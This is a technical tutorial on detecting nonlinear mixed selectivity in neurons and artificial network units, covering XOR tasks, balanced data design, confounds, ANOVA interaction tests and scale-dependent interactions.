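# Detecting conjunctive encoding of input and task context in neural network units

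## What it means for a unit to encode input and context together

A single unit in a neural network, biological or artificial, encodes input and context conjunctively when it responds to particular combinations of the two, and its response to a combination is not simply the sum of a response to the input and a response to the context. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity and have reported it most often in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible behaviour. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, point out that a typical artificial unit also sums signals from many sources and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Some mixing is therefore almost unavoidable in artificial networks, but it is harder to determine whether a given unit's mixing is additive or conjunctive.

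### One stimulus, two rules

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques on a task with four kinds of trial. The monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond. They were rewarded only when a square followed blue or a diamond followed green. They only had to keep their gaze fixed, and as they learned the task, they increasingly ended unrewarded trials early by looking away. Whether a square was a reason to keep looking therefore depended on the colour before it.

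Shape alone does not predict the reward, and neither does colour. Adding up separate evidence from the two does not work either. Suppose a decision mechanism assigns a score to each shape and a score to each colour, and the animal waits when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The task then requires

$$a_{\text{square}} + b_{\text{blue}} > \theta, \qquad a_{\text{diamond}} + b_{\text{green}} > \theta,$$
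$$a_{\text{diamond}} + b_{\text{blue}} < \theta, \qquad a_{\text{square}} + b_{\text{green}} < \theta.$$

No choice of scores can satisfy both of the first two lines of requirements. Adding the upper pair puts the sum of all four scores above $2\theta$, while adding the lower pair puts the same sum below $2\theta$. Some component before the decision must therefore respond to colour and shape in combination. This pattern is called exclusive-or (XOR).

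Some vocabulary makes this general. A unit is one recorded neuron, or one scalar element of an artificial network such as a hidden neuron. Its activation, $Y$, is its output: a spike count in a recording, a real number in an artificial network. The input variable, $X$, is the label that the analyst gives to the item the system is processing, in this case the shape. The context variable, $C$, is the label that the analyst gives to the condition under which the system processes it, in this case the colour. A cell is one combination of an input value and a context value, such as square after blue. (It is a cell of a table, not a nerve cell.)

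The reward rule is symmetrical, so the task itself doesn't determine that colour is the context and shape the input. The monkeys' behaviour gives some reason to treat them that way. Wójcik and colleagues found that, as the monkeys learned, a change of colour from the previous trial increasingly impaired their ability to quit unrewarded trials, while a change of shape had no detectable effect. One would expect this pattern if colour served as the rule.

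### Four kinds of response

The tables below give invented mean spike counts for five hypothetical units in this task. An input-only unit distinguishes the shapes and does not change with colour:

| Input only | After blue | After green |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 8 |
| Diamond | 2 | 2 |

A context-only unit does the reverse:

| Context only | After blue | After green |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 2 |
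| Diamond | 8 | 2 |

An additive unit responds to both variables, each in its own fixed amount. Here the square is worth four extra spikes whatever the colour, and blue is worth two whatever the shape:

| Additive | After blue | After green |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 6 |
| Diamond | 4 | 2 |

In a conjunctive unit the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. A gating unit is the simplest case. Shape matters to its activation after blue and not at all after green:

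| Conjunctive (gating) | After blue | After green |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 2 |
| Diamond | 2 | 2 |

An exclusive-or unit reverses its preference with the colour:

| Conjunctive (exclusive-or) | After blue | After green |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8 | 2 |
| Diamond | 2 | 8 |

Every row and column of this last table averages 5. An analyst who compared squares with diamonds across all trials, and then blue with green, would conclude that the unit was unrelated to the task, although its activity tracks the reward perfectly.

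Tye and colleagues describe input-only and context-only units as having pure selectivity, additive units as having linear mixed selectivity, and conjunctive units as having nonlinear mixed selectivity. In their account, a neuron receives one current from a stimulus-selective neuron and another from a context-selective neuron, and fires in proportion to the amount by which the total exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low enough, each current always has its full effect on firing, and the neuron is additive. If the threshold is so high that neither current alone can make the neuron fire, the same neuron with the same connections becomes a gating unit. An exclusive-or unit can't be built this way, because the inequalities above rule out any single threshold on a weighted sum, but it can be built by feeding it from two gating units, one for each rewarded pair.

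Responding to both variables is therefore not enough to make a unit conjunctive, and published counts do not always reflect this distinction. In an artificial recurrent network trained to use colour and motion cues, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about 21.6% of units were selective to both the task rule and the sensory stimulus. It counted a unit as selective to a variable if the unit responded differently to different values of that variable, a criterion that additive units meet as easily as gating units do.

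The labels also depend on which variables the analyst chooses. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to written praise and to spoken praise. It is additive with respect to those two variables, but purely selective for the total amount of praise. Likewise, the exclusive-or unit above is a pure "reward is coming" unit if reward is the variable of interest. Both descriptions of each unit are correct, so a claim that a unit is conjunctive means little unless the analyst names the variables.

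### What a linear readout can do with conjunctive units

The best-known explanation for why a network would contain many such units, rather than only the few a particular task requires, concerns what the next stage can do with the population's activity. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) observe that information can be present but hard to use. The retina, for example, holds everything needed to recognise an object, but only elaborate circuitry can extract it. As a conservative standard, they count information as usable if a linear readout can extract it. A linear readout computes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold, which a single downstream unit can do.

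Tye and colleagues' formulas can be used to check the argument. Let $S$ be 1 for the square and 0 for the diamond, and let $C$ be 1 for blue and 0 for green. Suppose three units have activations $r_1 = C$, $r_2 = S$ and $r_3 = 1 - S$. If each activation is an axis in three-dimensional space, the four cells of the task lie on a plane at the corners of a rectangle, with the rewarded cells at opposite corners. A linear readout divides the space with a flat surface, with "wait" on one side and "give up" on the other. No flat surface can separate the rewarded cells from the other two. Replacing $r_3$ with an additive unit, $r_4 = 1 - (S + C)/2$, only tilts the plane, so a linear readout still fails.

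Now replace it with $r_5 = 1 - SC$, a gating unit that falls silent for the square after blue and fires equally in the other three cells. The four points become the corners of a tetrahedron, and the readout

$$3 - r_1 - r_2 - 2r_5$$

equals 1 in both rewarded cells and 0 in both unrewarded ones. The same three units would also serve any other assignment of responses to the four cells, with different weights.

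With four cells, the gain looks modest because the flat arrangement blocks only two of the 16 ways to sort them into two responses, exclusive-or and its mirror image. The blocked share rises quickly as tasks grow, and with many conditions a low-dimensional arrangement blocks most sortings. Fusi and colleagues count the dimensions for two variables with $k$ values each. Pure units can span at most $2k - 1$ dimensions, including one for the offset from zero activity, while conjunctive units can span up to $k^2$, the number of cells. For ten stimuli in ten contexts, the limits are 19 and 100. The number of sortings available to a linear readout grows exponentially with the dimension.

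To reach the maximum dimensionality, units must respond in diverse as well as nonlinear ways, because a thousand copies of one gating unit add only one dimension. There is some evidence that animals depend on the extra dimensions. In prefrontal recordings that Fusi and colleagues review, dimensionality collapsed when monkeys made mistakes, even though a decoder could still identify both visual cues. This fits a failure to combine the cues better than a failure to see or remember them, but the correlation does not establish that the collapse caused the mistakes.

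A readout trained in one context can fail in another if it relies on a unit that encodes input and context together. Suppose a readout learns to tell square from diamond using only trials after blue. Whether it reads from the input-only, gating or exclusive-or unit in the tables, it learns the rule "more than 5 spikes means square". With the input-only unit, this rule also works after green without further training. With the gating unit, the readout classifies every trial after green as diamond, which is right half the time. With the exclusive-or unit, it is wrong on every trial after green.

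Wójcik and colleagues ran this kind of test on two simulated populations. In one, selectivity for colour, shape and their exclusive-or combination varied at random from unit to unit. Decoders could extract all three variables, but a decoder trained in one set of conditions performed at chance in another. In the other population, units were strongly selective only for the exclusive-or combination. A decoder for that combination generalized perfectly to conditions it had not been trained on, while decoders for colour and shape performed below chance, as in the example above. Both populations consist largely of conjunctive units, but the second is low-dimensional. The flexibility that Fusi and colleagues describe, and most of its drawbacks, come from units mixing variables in many different ways. In the macaques, the 376 recorded neurons resembled the random population early in learning and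 became more like the exclusive-or population later. Because the electrodes moved between sessions, this result shows a change across successive samples of neurons, not within individual neurons.

### Reliable transmission

A different argument for conjunctive units does not depend on linear readouts or on any particular task. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, asked which kind of code survives noise best when the amount of spiking is the same. (They count additive mixing as "pure", so their comparison is between conjunctive codes and everything else.) Their stimuli have $K$ features, and in a code of order $O$ each neuron responds to one combination of $O$ feature values. Noise causes an error when it pushes the response to one stimulus closer to the response for another, so what matters is the smallest distance $\Delta$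 between any two response patterns, relative to the energy $P$ that the spikes cost. They derive

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K}.$$

With two shapes and two colours, a pure code has four neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, and every stimulus activates two of them. When only the colour changes, the shape neuron keeps firing and does not help distinguish the two stimuli. A conjunctive code also has four neurons, one for each combination of shape and colour. Every stimulus activates only one, so all of the spiking distinguishes that stimulus from the rest. For equal energy, the squared distance between the responses to two stimuli that differ only in colour is twice as large in the conjunctive code as in the pure code.

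Errors fall much faster than distance grows because large noise is much rarer than small noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, which Johnston and colleagues use for their comparisons, their approximation gives about seven errors per million for the pure code in this small example and about three per ten billion for the conjunctive code. In their own calculations, which used five values per feature and various numbers of features, pure codes also made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best conjunctive code.

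The advantage of conjunctive codes has limits, most obviously because they need more neurons. With ten shapes and ten colours, a pure code needs 20 neurons and a conjunctive code needs 100. Johnston and colleagues find that conjunctive codes still perform better under a wide range of conditions when the energy needed to maintain idle neurons is included. The size of errors can also matter, as well as their frequency. When a fully conjunctive code fails, the wrong answer is as likely to be far from the truth as near it, so for graded quantities such as orientation, pure codes have a smaller average squared error when energy is scarce. Some kinds of noise in the input before encoding also impair conjunctive codes more than pure codes.

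If reliability is a reason for conjunctive coding, such coding should appear even when behaviour does not require it. Johnston and colleagues examined recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of parietal cortex, made while monkeys sorted moving patterns into categories. The experiment varied two features that were behaviourally unrelated, yet neurons mixed them nonlinearly. This result is consistent with their prediction, but it would also be expected if nonlinear mixing were simply a consequence of neurons having thresholds.

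### Uncertainty in bits

Spike counts vary from trial to trial, and a table of means leaves that variation out. Information theory offers a way to measure how strongly two variables depend on each other, noise included. It begins with entropy, the uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The entropy of a fair coin flip is 1 bit. Suppose a friend watches the coin land and calls out the result, but misreports it one time in ten. After hearing the call, a listener still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The call has removed the other 0.53 bits, and this average reduction is the mutual information between call and coin:

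$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

A friend who never errs provides the full bit, and one who guesses without looking provides none.

For a unit, $Y$ is the activation and $X$ is the shape. If the exclusive-or unit always fired exactly 8 or 2 spikes and all four combinations of shape and colour were equally common, neither shape nor colour alone would give any information about its activation, but together they would give one bit. Information available only from the combination is called synergy. A gating unit's activation depends partly on each variable alone and partly on the combination.

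An analyst with activations from all four cells can therefore ask whether the unit's mean response contains an interaction, which is a part that remains after the average effects of input and context are removed. The analyst can also ask how the information that input and context give about the activation divides into what only one of them provides, what either provides, and what only the two together provide.

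## Choosing the input and context variables and collecting balanced data

To answer either of those questions, the analyst must first choose the rows and columns of a table. In the macaque task the choice is easy, since every trial had one colour and one shape. In a network with several kinds of connection, or in a page of text, the analyst has to decide what counts as context, and no later calculation can correct a bad decision.

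### Three ways to define context

Some units receive input and context through separate connections. In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023) model their artificial neuron on the cortical layer-5 pyramidal neuron, which receives signals from lower cortical areas on its basal dendrites and from higher areas on its apical dendrites. The artificial neuron computes one weighted sum of its "receptive" inputs and another of its "contextual" inputs. An analyst can use these two sums directly as $X$ and $C$.

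Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, trained networks of such neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Their neurons also receive signals from neighbours in the same layer. With those at zero, the drive to a hidden neuron is

$$A = F\,[\,0.85 + 0.1\,\sigma(2FC)\,],$$

where $F$ is the sum of the feedforward inputs, $C$ is the sum of the contextual inputs, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If $F$ is 0, the drive is 0 whatever the context. If $F$ is 2, moving $C$ from $-1$ to $1$ raises the drive from about 1.70 to 1.90. During training the contextual connections carry the correct label, and for evaluation Schneider and colleagues withhold it by setting $C$ to 0.

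The main advantage of this definition is that a pathway can be controlled separately. In the rat experiments of *GABAB Receptor-Mediated Regulation of Dendro-Somatic Synergy in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, researchers injected current into the cell body and the apical dendrite at once, in 25 to 49 combinations of strengths. Such data support a causal conclusion about how the neuron combines two streams of signals, but they don't show what either stream represents in a behaving animal. Separately wired streams can also be statistically dependent, as in the digit networks, where the label matches the image by design.

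More often the experimenter sets the context with a cue, an instruction or a reward schedule. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) use the example of an animal that goes left or right according to the pitch of a tone. In some periods correct left choices earn more, and in others correct right choices do. Pitch is the input and the reward schedule is the context. If the experimenter assigns the schedule at random and a neuron responds differently to the same pitch under the two schedules, the change of schedule caused the difference. We don't know how, though, and the schedule may have acted through something that changed with it, such as the animal's motivation.

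With text, context usually means a property of the surrounding material, such as its language, topic or position. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) identifies language-specific neurons in language models by measuring how often each neuron activates in each language and selecting those active mainly in one or two. This shows that a neuron is associated with a language label, but not that language is the property that matters, because changing the language also changes the words, the grammar and often the subject. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, the description of one neuron selected for its relation to language mentions Arabic grammatical forms, prefixes and religious or formal text. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried to separate culture from language, and on average only 56.7% of its culture-specific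 neurons qualified as purely cultural.

### Crossed data and equal cell counts

Data are crossed when every input value occurs in every context, and balanced when each combination of input and context also has the same number of samples. Crossing makes it possible to separate the effects of input and context. Balance prevents the effect of one from being mistaken for the effect of the other in any calculation that averages over these combinations.

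Consider a unit that copies a binary context and ignores the input completely: its activation is 0 in context 0 and 1 in context 1. In a sample of 1,000, input and context agree 90% of the time:

| Number of samples | Context 0 | Context 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 450 | 50 |
| Input 1 | 50 | 450 |

Because the activation always equals the context, it also matches the input in 90% of samples. Each activation value is equally common overall, so the mutual information between activation and input is

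$$I(Y;X) = 0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

These 0.53 bits match the figure for the friend who misreports one coin flip in ten, but here the input has no effect on the unit. An analyst who measured only $I(Y;X)$ would conclude that the unit detects the input fairly well. A partial information decomposition counts the 0.53 bits as shared, since the context provides them too. The spurious information falls to about 0.19 bits when input and context agree 75% of the time and disappears at 50%. At 100% agreement it is a full bit, and two of the combinations of input and context never occur, so no analysis of these data can show whether the unit follows the input or the context.

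Within either column of the table, the activation doesn't change with the input. The cell averages are therefore correct even though the data are unbalanced, and holding context fixed shows that the unit copies context. To balance the whole table, the analyst can draw 50 samples from each cell, which brings $I(Y;X)$ to zero but discards 800 of the 1,000 samples. Repeating the draw makes the result depend less on which samples are kept. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* subsampled 100 times in a brain-imaging analysis to balance response direction and task rule.

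A design can balance the variables of interest and still leave another variable confounded with one of them. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, the researchers balanced responses, outcomes and reward sizes against one another, but four geometric shapes always led to a picture of a house and four others always led to a face. Brain activity that seemed to anticipate a house might therefore have reflected the four shapes. Subsampling trials cannot fix this, because no shape preceded both outcomes. The researchers instead regrouped the trial types so that each of two groups had equal numbers of houses and faces, left and right responses, and high and low rewards, which meant that a decoder that could still tell the groups apart was using shape.

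Even a balanced dataset can give misleading decoding accuracy when the decoder is tested on held-out trials. Suppose there are ten trials in each of two contexts, and the decoder has learned only which context is more common in its training data. Holding out one trial leaves nine training trials from its context and ten from the other, so the decoder guesses the other context and is wrong every time. Görgen (2017) warns that combining traditional design principles with cross-validation can produce accuracies that are too high or below chance. The proposed safeguard, the "same analysis approach", is to run the identical analysis on the design variables, control data and simulations. If a decoder can predict the context from trial number alone, its accuracy on neural activity is weak evidence that the units encode context.

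### How fine the labels should be

Labels that are too coarse can hide an interaction. Suppose the exclusive-or unit from the macaque example is recorded in an experiment with squares, diamonds and circles, and the analyst labels the shapes only as "angular" or "round". After each color, blue or green, half the angular shapes produce 8 spikes and half produce 2. The average is 5 for both colors, so it doesn't show the interaction between shape and color.

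Coarse labels can also create an interaction that isn't there. For example, a unit might respond to individual words, with an activation of 10 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 2 for any plant, regardless of context. Suppose the analyst labels words only as animals or plants, and "cat" makes up 80% of the animal words in one context and 20% in the other. The unit's average activation for animals is then 8 in the first context and 2 in the second, while its average for plants is 2 in both. These averages match the gating unit's. Equalising the number of animal words across contexts would not change them; the proportions of individual words within each category also have to match.

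Finer labels reduce both problems, but the number of cells is the number of input values times the number of contexts. With ten of each, 1,000 samples give an average of ten per cell. With 100 inputs and 20 contexts, there are 2,000 cells, and 1,000 samples spread at random would leave about 1,200 of them empty and another 600 with a single sample. A single sample isn't enough to distinguish a special response to that combination from noise.

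Kaufman and colleagues point out that a neuron tends to respond similarly in neighbouring bins of a continuous variable such as stimulus strength. Twenty bins may therefore amount to far fewer than twenty independent conditions.

### Difficulty, position and other unlabelled variables

One rule is often harder than another, and a unit whose activity varies with difficulty will then distinguish the rules without encoding either. Difficulty alone can alter brain activity. *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal* compared easy and hard blocks of the same motion task using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small volumes of tissue rather than in single neurons. In all seven visual regions tested, activity patterns were more similar between blocks of equal difficulty than between blocks of different difficulty.

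Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, found that differences in reaction time could account for an apparent encoding of rules. A decoder could identify the rule from activity in prefrontal regions, but not after they controlled for reaction time. Counterbalancing across participants had not removed this confound. If one person is slower under the first rule and another is slower under the second, the two differences cancel when averaged. Decoding accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of a difference, so both differences raise it. A count of "context-selective" units has the same weakness, since a unit adds to the count whichever context it prefers.

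It is less clear how often this happens. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, checked their own data and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding. Similarly, in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, neural representations of reward and difficulty remained after the researchers removed the part related to reaction time. Checking takes little effort, but a signal that disappears under such a control is hard to interpret, because the brain's processing of a rule may itself slow the response.

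Context can also be confounded with time. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical analysis in which neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. Two unrelated quantities that change slowly will often correlate, and context changes slowly when the experimenter runs it in long blocks. Drift can even mimic conjunctive encoding. Suppose each context gets one block, and a neuron's responses halve between the first block and the second. Average responses of 8 and 4 spikes to two inputs become 4 and 2, so the difference between the inputs also halves, which looks like an effect of context. Switching contexts many times within a session breaks the link between context and drift. In text, varying where in a passage each context occurs helps avoid mistaking a unit sensitive to position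 for one sensitive to topic.

### A test for naturalistic experiments

When an animal moves freely, its behavior determines how often each input occurs. Chen, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed a test for this situation in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of eight mice in a T-shaped maze, first while the mice performed a memory task for a water reward and then while they explored freely. The input was which of three maze sections the mouse was in, and the context was whether it was performing the task or running freely.

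The test trains a decoder to predict location from the spike counts of all the recorded neurons in one context, then measures its accuracy on new data from both contexts. It does the same with a decoder trained in the other context. Writing $a_{TF}$ for the accuracy of a decoder trained on task data and tested on free running, and so on, the statistic is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{TT} + a_{FF} - a_{TF} - a_{FT}\right).$$

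If the neurons respond to each location in the same way in both contexts, $D$ should be zero on average. Chen and colleagues divide $D$ by a deliberately large estimate of its standard error to obtain a p-value. They avoid the simpler method of training one decoder per context and comparing the two on a single test set. Two decoders always differ a little because their training samples differ, and with enough test data even that difference becomes statistically significant.

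The procedure deals with the uncontrolled data in several steps. It subsamples so that each location is equally common in every comparison, and averages the results over 400 random repetitions. It trains separate decoders for movement towards the arms and back towards the base, because direction might change the code for location. It inflates the variance of the accuracies by a factor of 12, because spike counts from successive 40-millisecond intervals are not independent.

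In one session, decoders were right 61% of the time within a context and 35% across contexts, where chance was 33%. The effect was significant in 11 of 12 sessions. The p-values behind that count depend heavily on the assumed factor of 12, which Chen and colleagues chose from their knowledge of the recordings. When they estimated the factor from the data instead, it came out between 39 and 58, and only one session remained significant, though they consider these estimates too conservative. The effect is probably real, because accuracy was lower across contexts in every session.

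An additive unit can also produce a positive $D$, so a positive $D$ alone is not evidence of conjunctive encoding. The additive unit from the earlier tables fires 8 spikes for square and 4 for diamond after blue, and 6 and 2 after green. With a little symmetrical noise, a decoder trained after blue places its threshold at 6 and misclassifies half the squares after green. A decoder trained after green misclassifies half the diamonds after blue, so $D$ is 0.25, compared with 1 for the exclusive-or unit. Kaufman and colleagues expect a linear decoder to work across contexts when all neurons are additive, but this requires the same threshold to work in both contexts. Subtracting each context's average activation before training would remove this shift, provided the inputs are balanced.

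Chen and colleagues' proof that the test keeps false positives at the stated rate covers only an idealised case without confounds. For other cases they rely on simulations, in which the test produced no false positives. The test also needs every location to occur in both contexts, and it controls only for measured confounds. In the mouse experiment, free running always came after the task, so slow drift over the session or reduced thirst could produce the same result as a change of context.

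### Checklist before computing anything

1. Name the input and the context, and state whether a pathway, an experimental condition or a property of the material defines the context.
2. Count the samples in every cell. Drop or merge values that leave cells empty, and report what was lost.
3. Balance the cells by design if possible, or by repeated subsampling if not.
4. Check that the mixture of items inside each cell is the same across contexts, and repeat the analysis with a finer label where the data allow.
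5. List everything else that changes with the context, including difficulty, reaction time, position and time in the session, and run the same analysis on each.

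## Testing for an interaction in the unit's mean activation

Once the cells are balanced, the analyst can average the activations in each cell and estimate how much of the pattern an additive unit could have produced. The standard tool is two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which splits the variation in a unit's activation into parts due to the input, the context, their interaction and everything else. The results are harder to interpret than to compute, because the size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, depends on the scale on which activation is measured.

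### Splitting the variance

Suppose there are $a$ input values and $b$ contexts, with $n$ samples in each cell. Let $y_{xck}$ be the $k$-th sample with input $x$ in context $c$. The decomposition takes five steps.

1. Average all the samples to get the grand mean, $\bar y$.
2. Average the samples with input $x$ across all contexts and subtract the grand mean. This is the input effect, $\alpha_x = \bar y_x - \bar y$.
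3. Do the same for each context to get the context effect, $\beta_c = \bar y_c - \bar y$.
4. Subtract the grand mean and both effects from each cell mean. What remains is the interaction, $\gamma_{xc} = \bar y_{xc} - \bar y - \alpha_x - \beta_c$.
5. Subtract the cell mean from each sample to get the within-cell variation, $\varepsilon_{xck} = y_{xck} - \bar y_{xc}$.

Each sample is then the sum of five terms:

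$$y_{xck} = \bar y + \alpha_x + \beta_c + \gamma_{xc} + \varepsilon_{xck}.$$

In balanced data the last four terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their average squares add up to the total variance:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_X + V_C + V_{XC} + V_{\text{within}}.$$

The first three terms on the right make up the between-cell variance. $V_X$ and $V_C$ are the main effects, and $V_{XC}$ is the interaction.

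Take a unit with two input values and two contexts that stays at 0 in three cells and reaches 4 in the last. Its grand mean is 1. The average is 0 for one input and 2 for the other, so the input effects are $-1$ and $+1$, and the context effects are the same. An additive unit with these effects would have cell means of $-1$, 1, 1 and 3. The actual means differ from those by $+1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+1$, which makes $V_{XC}$ equal to 1, exactly as large as each main effect. Here is the same calculation for three units:

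| Unit | Cell means | $V_X$ | $V_C$ | $V_{XC}$ | Interaction share of between-cell variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Additive | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Gating | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The gating unit responds to only one combination of input and task context, yet two-thirds of its between-cell variance lies in the main effects. An analyst who required the interaction to be the largest part would not count the unit as conjunctive. A unit can clearly respond to a combination and still have a small interaction share, so a large main effect is not evidence against conjunctive encoding.

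The interaction share also depends on the size of the table. For a unit that responds in only one cell of a table with $k$ inputs and $k$ contexts, the share is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is one-third for $k=2$ and about 82% for $k=10$. Interaction shares from experiments with different numbers of conditions are therefore not directly comparable.

### The F test and the size of the effect

Noise in the samples makes the cell means slightly wrong, so even an additive unit will show some interaction in real data. The F test compares the interaction with what noise alone would produce. With $N = abn$ samples in total,

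$$F = \frac{V_{XC}\,/\,[(a-1)(b-1)]}{V_{\text{within}}\,/\,(N - ab)}.$$

If there is no interaction, the numerator and the denominator estimate the same quantity and $F$ is usually close to 1. Suppose the gating unit has ten samples per cell and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 3.6. Then $F = 1/(3.6/36) = 10$. Without an interaction, an $F$ at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand. This p-value assumes independent samples and normal noise of equal variance in every cell. Spike counts often violate the equal-variance assumption, since they tend to vary more when their mean is higher.

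With 100 samples per cell and the same means and noise, $F$ rises to 110. The unit is no more conjunctive than before, so a report should also give an effect size. In the ten-sample example, the interaction accounts for 33% of the between-cell variance, 15% of the total variance, and 22% of the variance left after removing the main effects. The between-cell share describes the pattern of mean responses across cells, while the other two also depend on how noisy the unit is.

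The between-cell share is misleading for units that barely respond. Noise in the cell means spreads over the three parts in proportion to their degrees of freedom. In a table of ten inputs and ten contexts, the interaction has 81 of the 99 degrees of freedom. A unit that ignores both variables therefore has an interaction share of 82% on average, the same as a unit tuned to a single cell. It makes sense to calculate the share only for units whose between-cell variance clearly exceeds the noise.

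*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the test in a typical way. Monkeys saw two squares, separated by a three-second delay, and judged whether their locations matched. The input was the location of a square, and the context was whether it came first or second. Dang, Li and colleagues classified a neuron as nonlinear mixed if it had a significant interaction. If it didn't, they classified it as linear mixed if both main effects were significant, and as "classic" if only one was.

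With a significance threshold of 0.05, this rule would label about 20 of the 404 prefrontal neurons in the study nonlinear even if all of them were additive. It also treats a non-significant interaction as evidence of additivity, even though there may have been too few trials to detect one. Dang and colleagues used $F$ itself to compare the size of interactions in correct and error trials. Because the larger set of trials would tend to give the larger $F$, they first drew equal numbers of trials from both sets, and repeated the draw 50 times.

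### Interactions that depend on the scale

Consider a unit with cell means of 1, 2, 2 and 4. Changing the input doubles its activation, and so does changing the context. The main effects are each 0.5625 and the interaction is 0.0625, about 5% of the between-cell variance. After taking logarithms to base 2, the means are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and there is no interaction at all. (In noisy data, the analyst should transform each sample before averaging, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.)

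Changing the scale can also create an interaction. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. Initial speed and added speed therefore interact when the outcome is measured as travel time, though not when it is measured as speed.

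Psychologists have argued about this since Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that conclusions about an underlying quantity require some assumption about how the measurement depends on it. Memory researchers, for example, measure the probability of recall to study the strength of a memory, but nobody knows how the two are related. This is less of a problem for an artificial unit because the next layer receives weighted sums of activations, not of their logarithms, so the 5% interaction is real for a linear readout. Whether the unit itself combined its incoming signals additively is a separate question, which should be tested on the weighted sum before the unit's nonlinear function.

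Some interactions survive every increasing transformation. Suppose a unit fires more for squares than for diamonds after blue, and less for squares than for diamonds after green. An increasing transformation preserves the order of the means, so the difference between square and diamond stays positive after blue and negative after green. Additivity requires these two differences to be equal, so no increasing transformation can remove the interaction. An interaction also survives if the order of the contexts reverses between inputs. In a two-by-two table with no reversal and no ties, there is always an increasing transformation that removes the interaction.

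*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a quick check for a two-by-two table. If the interaction is larger than the smaller main effect, no monotonic transformation can remove it. If it is smaller than both main effects, some monotonic transformation can. This follows from the decomposition, in which the input effect is $\alpha + \gamma$ in one context and $\alpha - \gamma$ in the other. These have opposite signs only when $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$ in absolute value. The same holds for the context effect, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. By this check, the exclusive-or unit's interaction cannot be removed, but the interaction in the unit with means 1, 2, 2 and 4 can.

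The same article extends the warning to main effects. The smallest of the three effects, whether it is a main effect or the interaction, depends on the scale. Suppose the means in the two task contexts are 16 and 1 for one input and 4 and 4 for the other. The first input has the higher average, 8.5 against 4. In logarithms to base 2, the means become 4 and 0 for the first input and 2 and 2 for the second, so the input effect vanishes while the interaction remains.

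In larger tables, an interaction can survive transformation even without a reversal. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) addresses how to test whether an interaction is removable. Garcia-Marques and colleagues also suggest trying several plausible transformations, but they caution that an effect that survives all of them may still not be real on the underlying scale.

### Rectified activations

Many artificial units are rectified, which means they output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose changing the input adds 4 to the sum, changing the context adds another 4, and the sum starts at $-4$. The four sums are $-4$, 0, 0 and 4, which are additive. But the activations are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so this is the gating unit in the table above.

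This case falls exactly on the boundary of the rule, because the interaction equals each main effect. No strictly increasing transformation of the activations can remove the interaction, since the three zeros stay equal. But rectification, which is not strictly increasing, creates the whole interaction here by mapping all negative sums to zero.

Wagenmakers and colleagues describe such interactions as lying on the cusp between removable and nonremovable. Garcia-Marques and colleagues advise caution when the cells might be equal only because the measurement has reached its floor. This is a serious concern for a recorded neuron, because a spike count of zero hides any difference in the currents below threshold. For an artificial unit, the analyst can repeat the decomposition on the weighted sums of its inputs.

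With a little noise, the example is no longer on the boundary. If the weighted sum fluctuates normally around each of its four values with a standard deviation of 4, the average activations become about 0.33, 1.60, 1.60 and 4.33. The interaction now accounts for only 6% of the between-cell variance, and an increasing transformation of the means could remove it, even though the connections and the threshold are the same. Some samples now exceed the threshold in every cell, so the average activation follows a smooth curve instead of one with a sharp corner.

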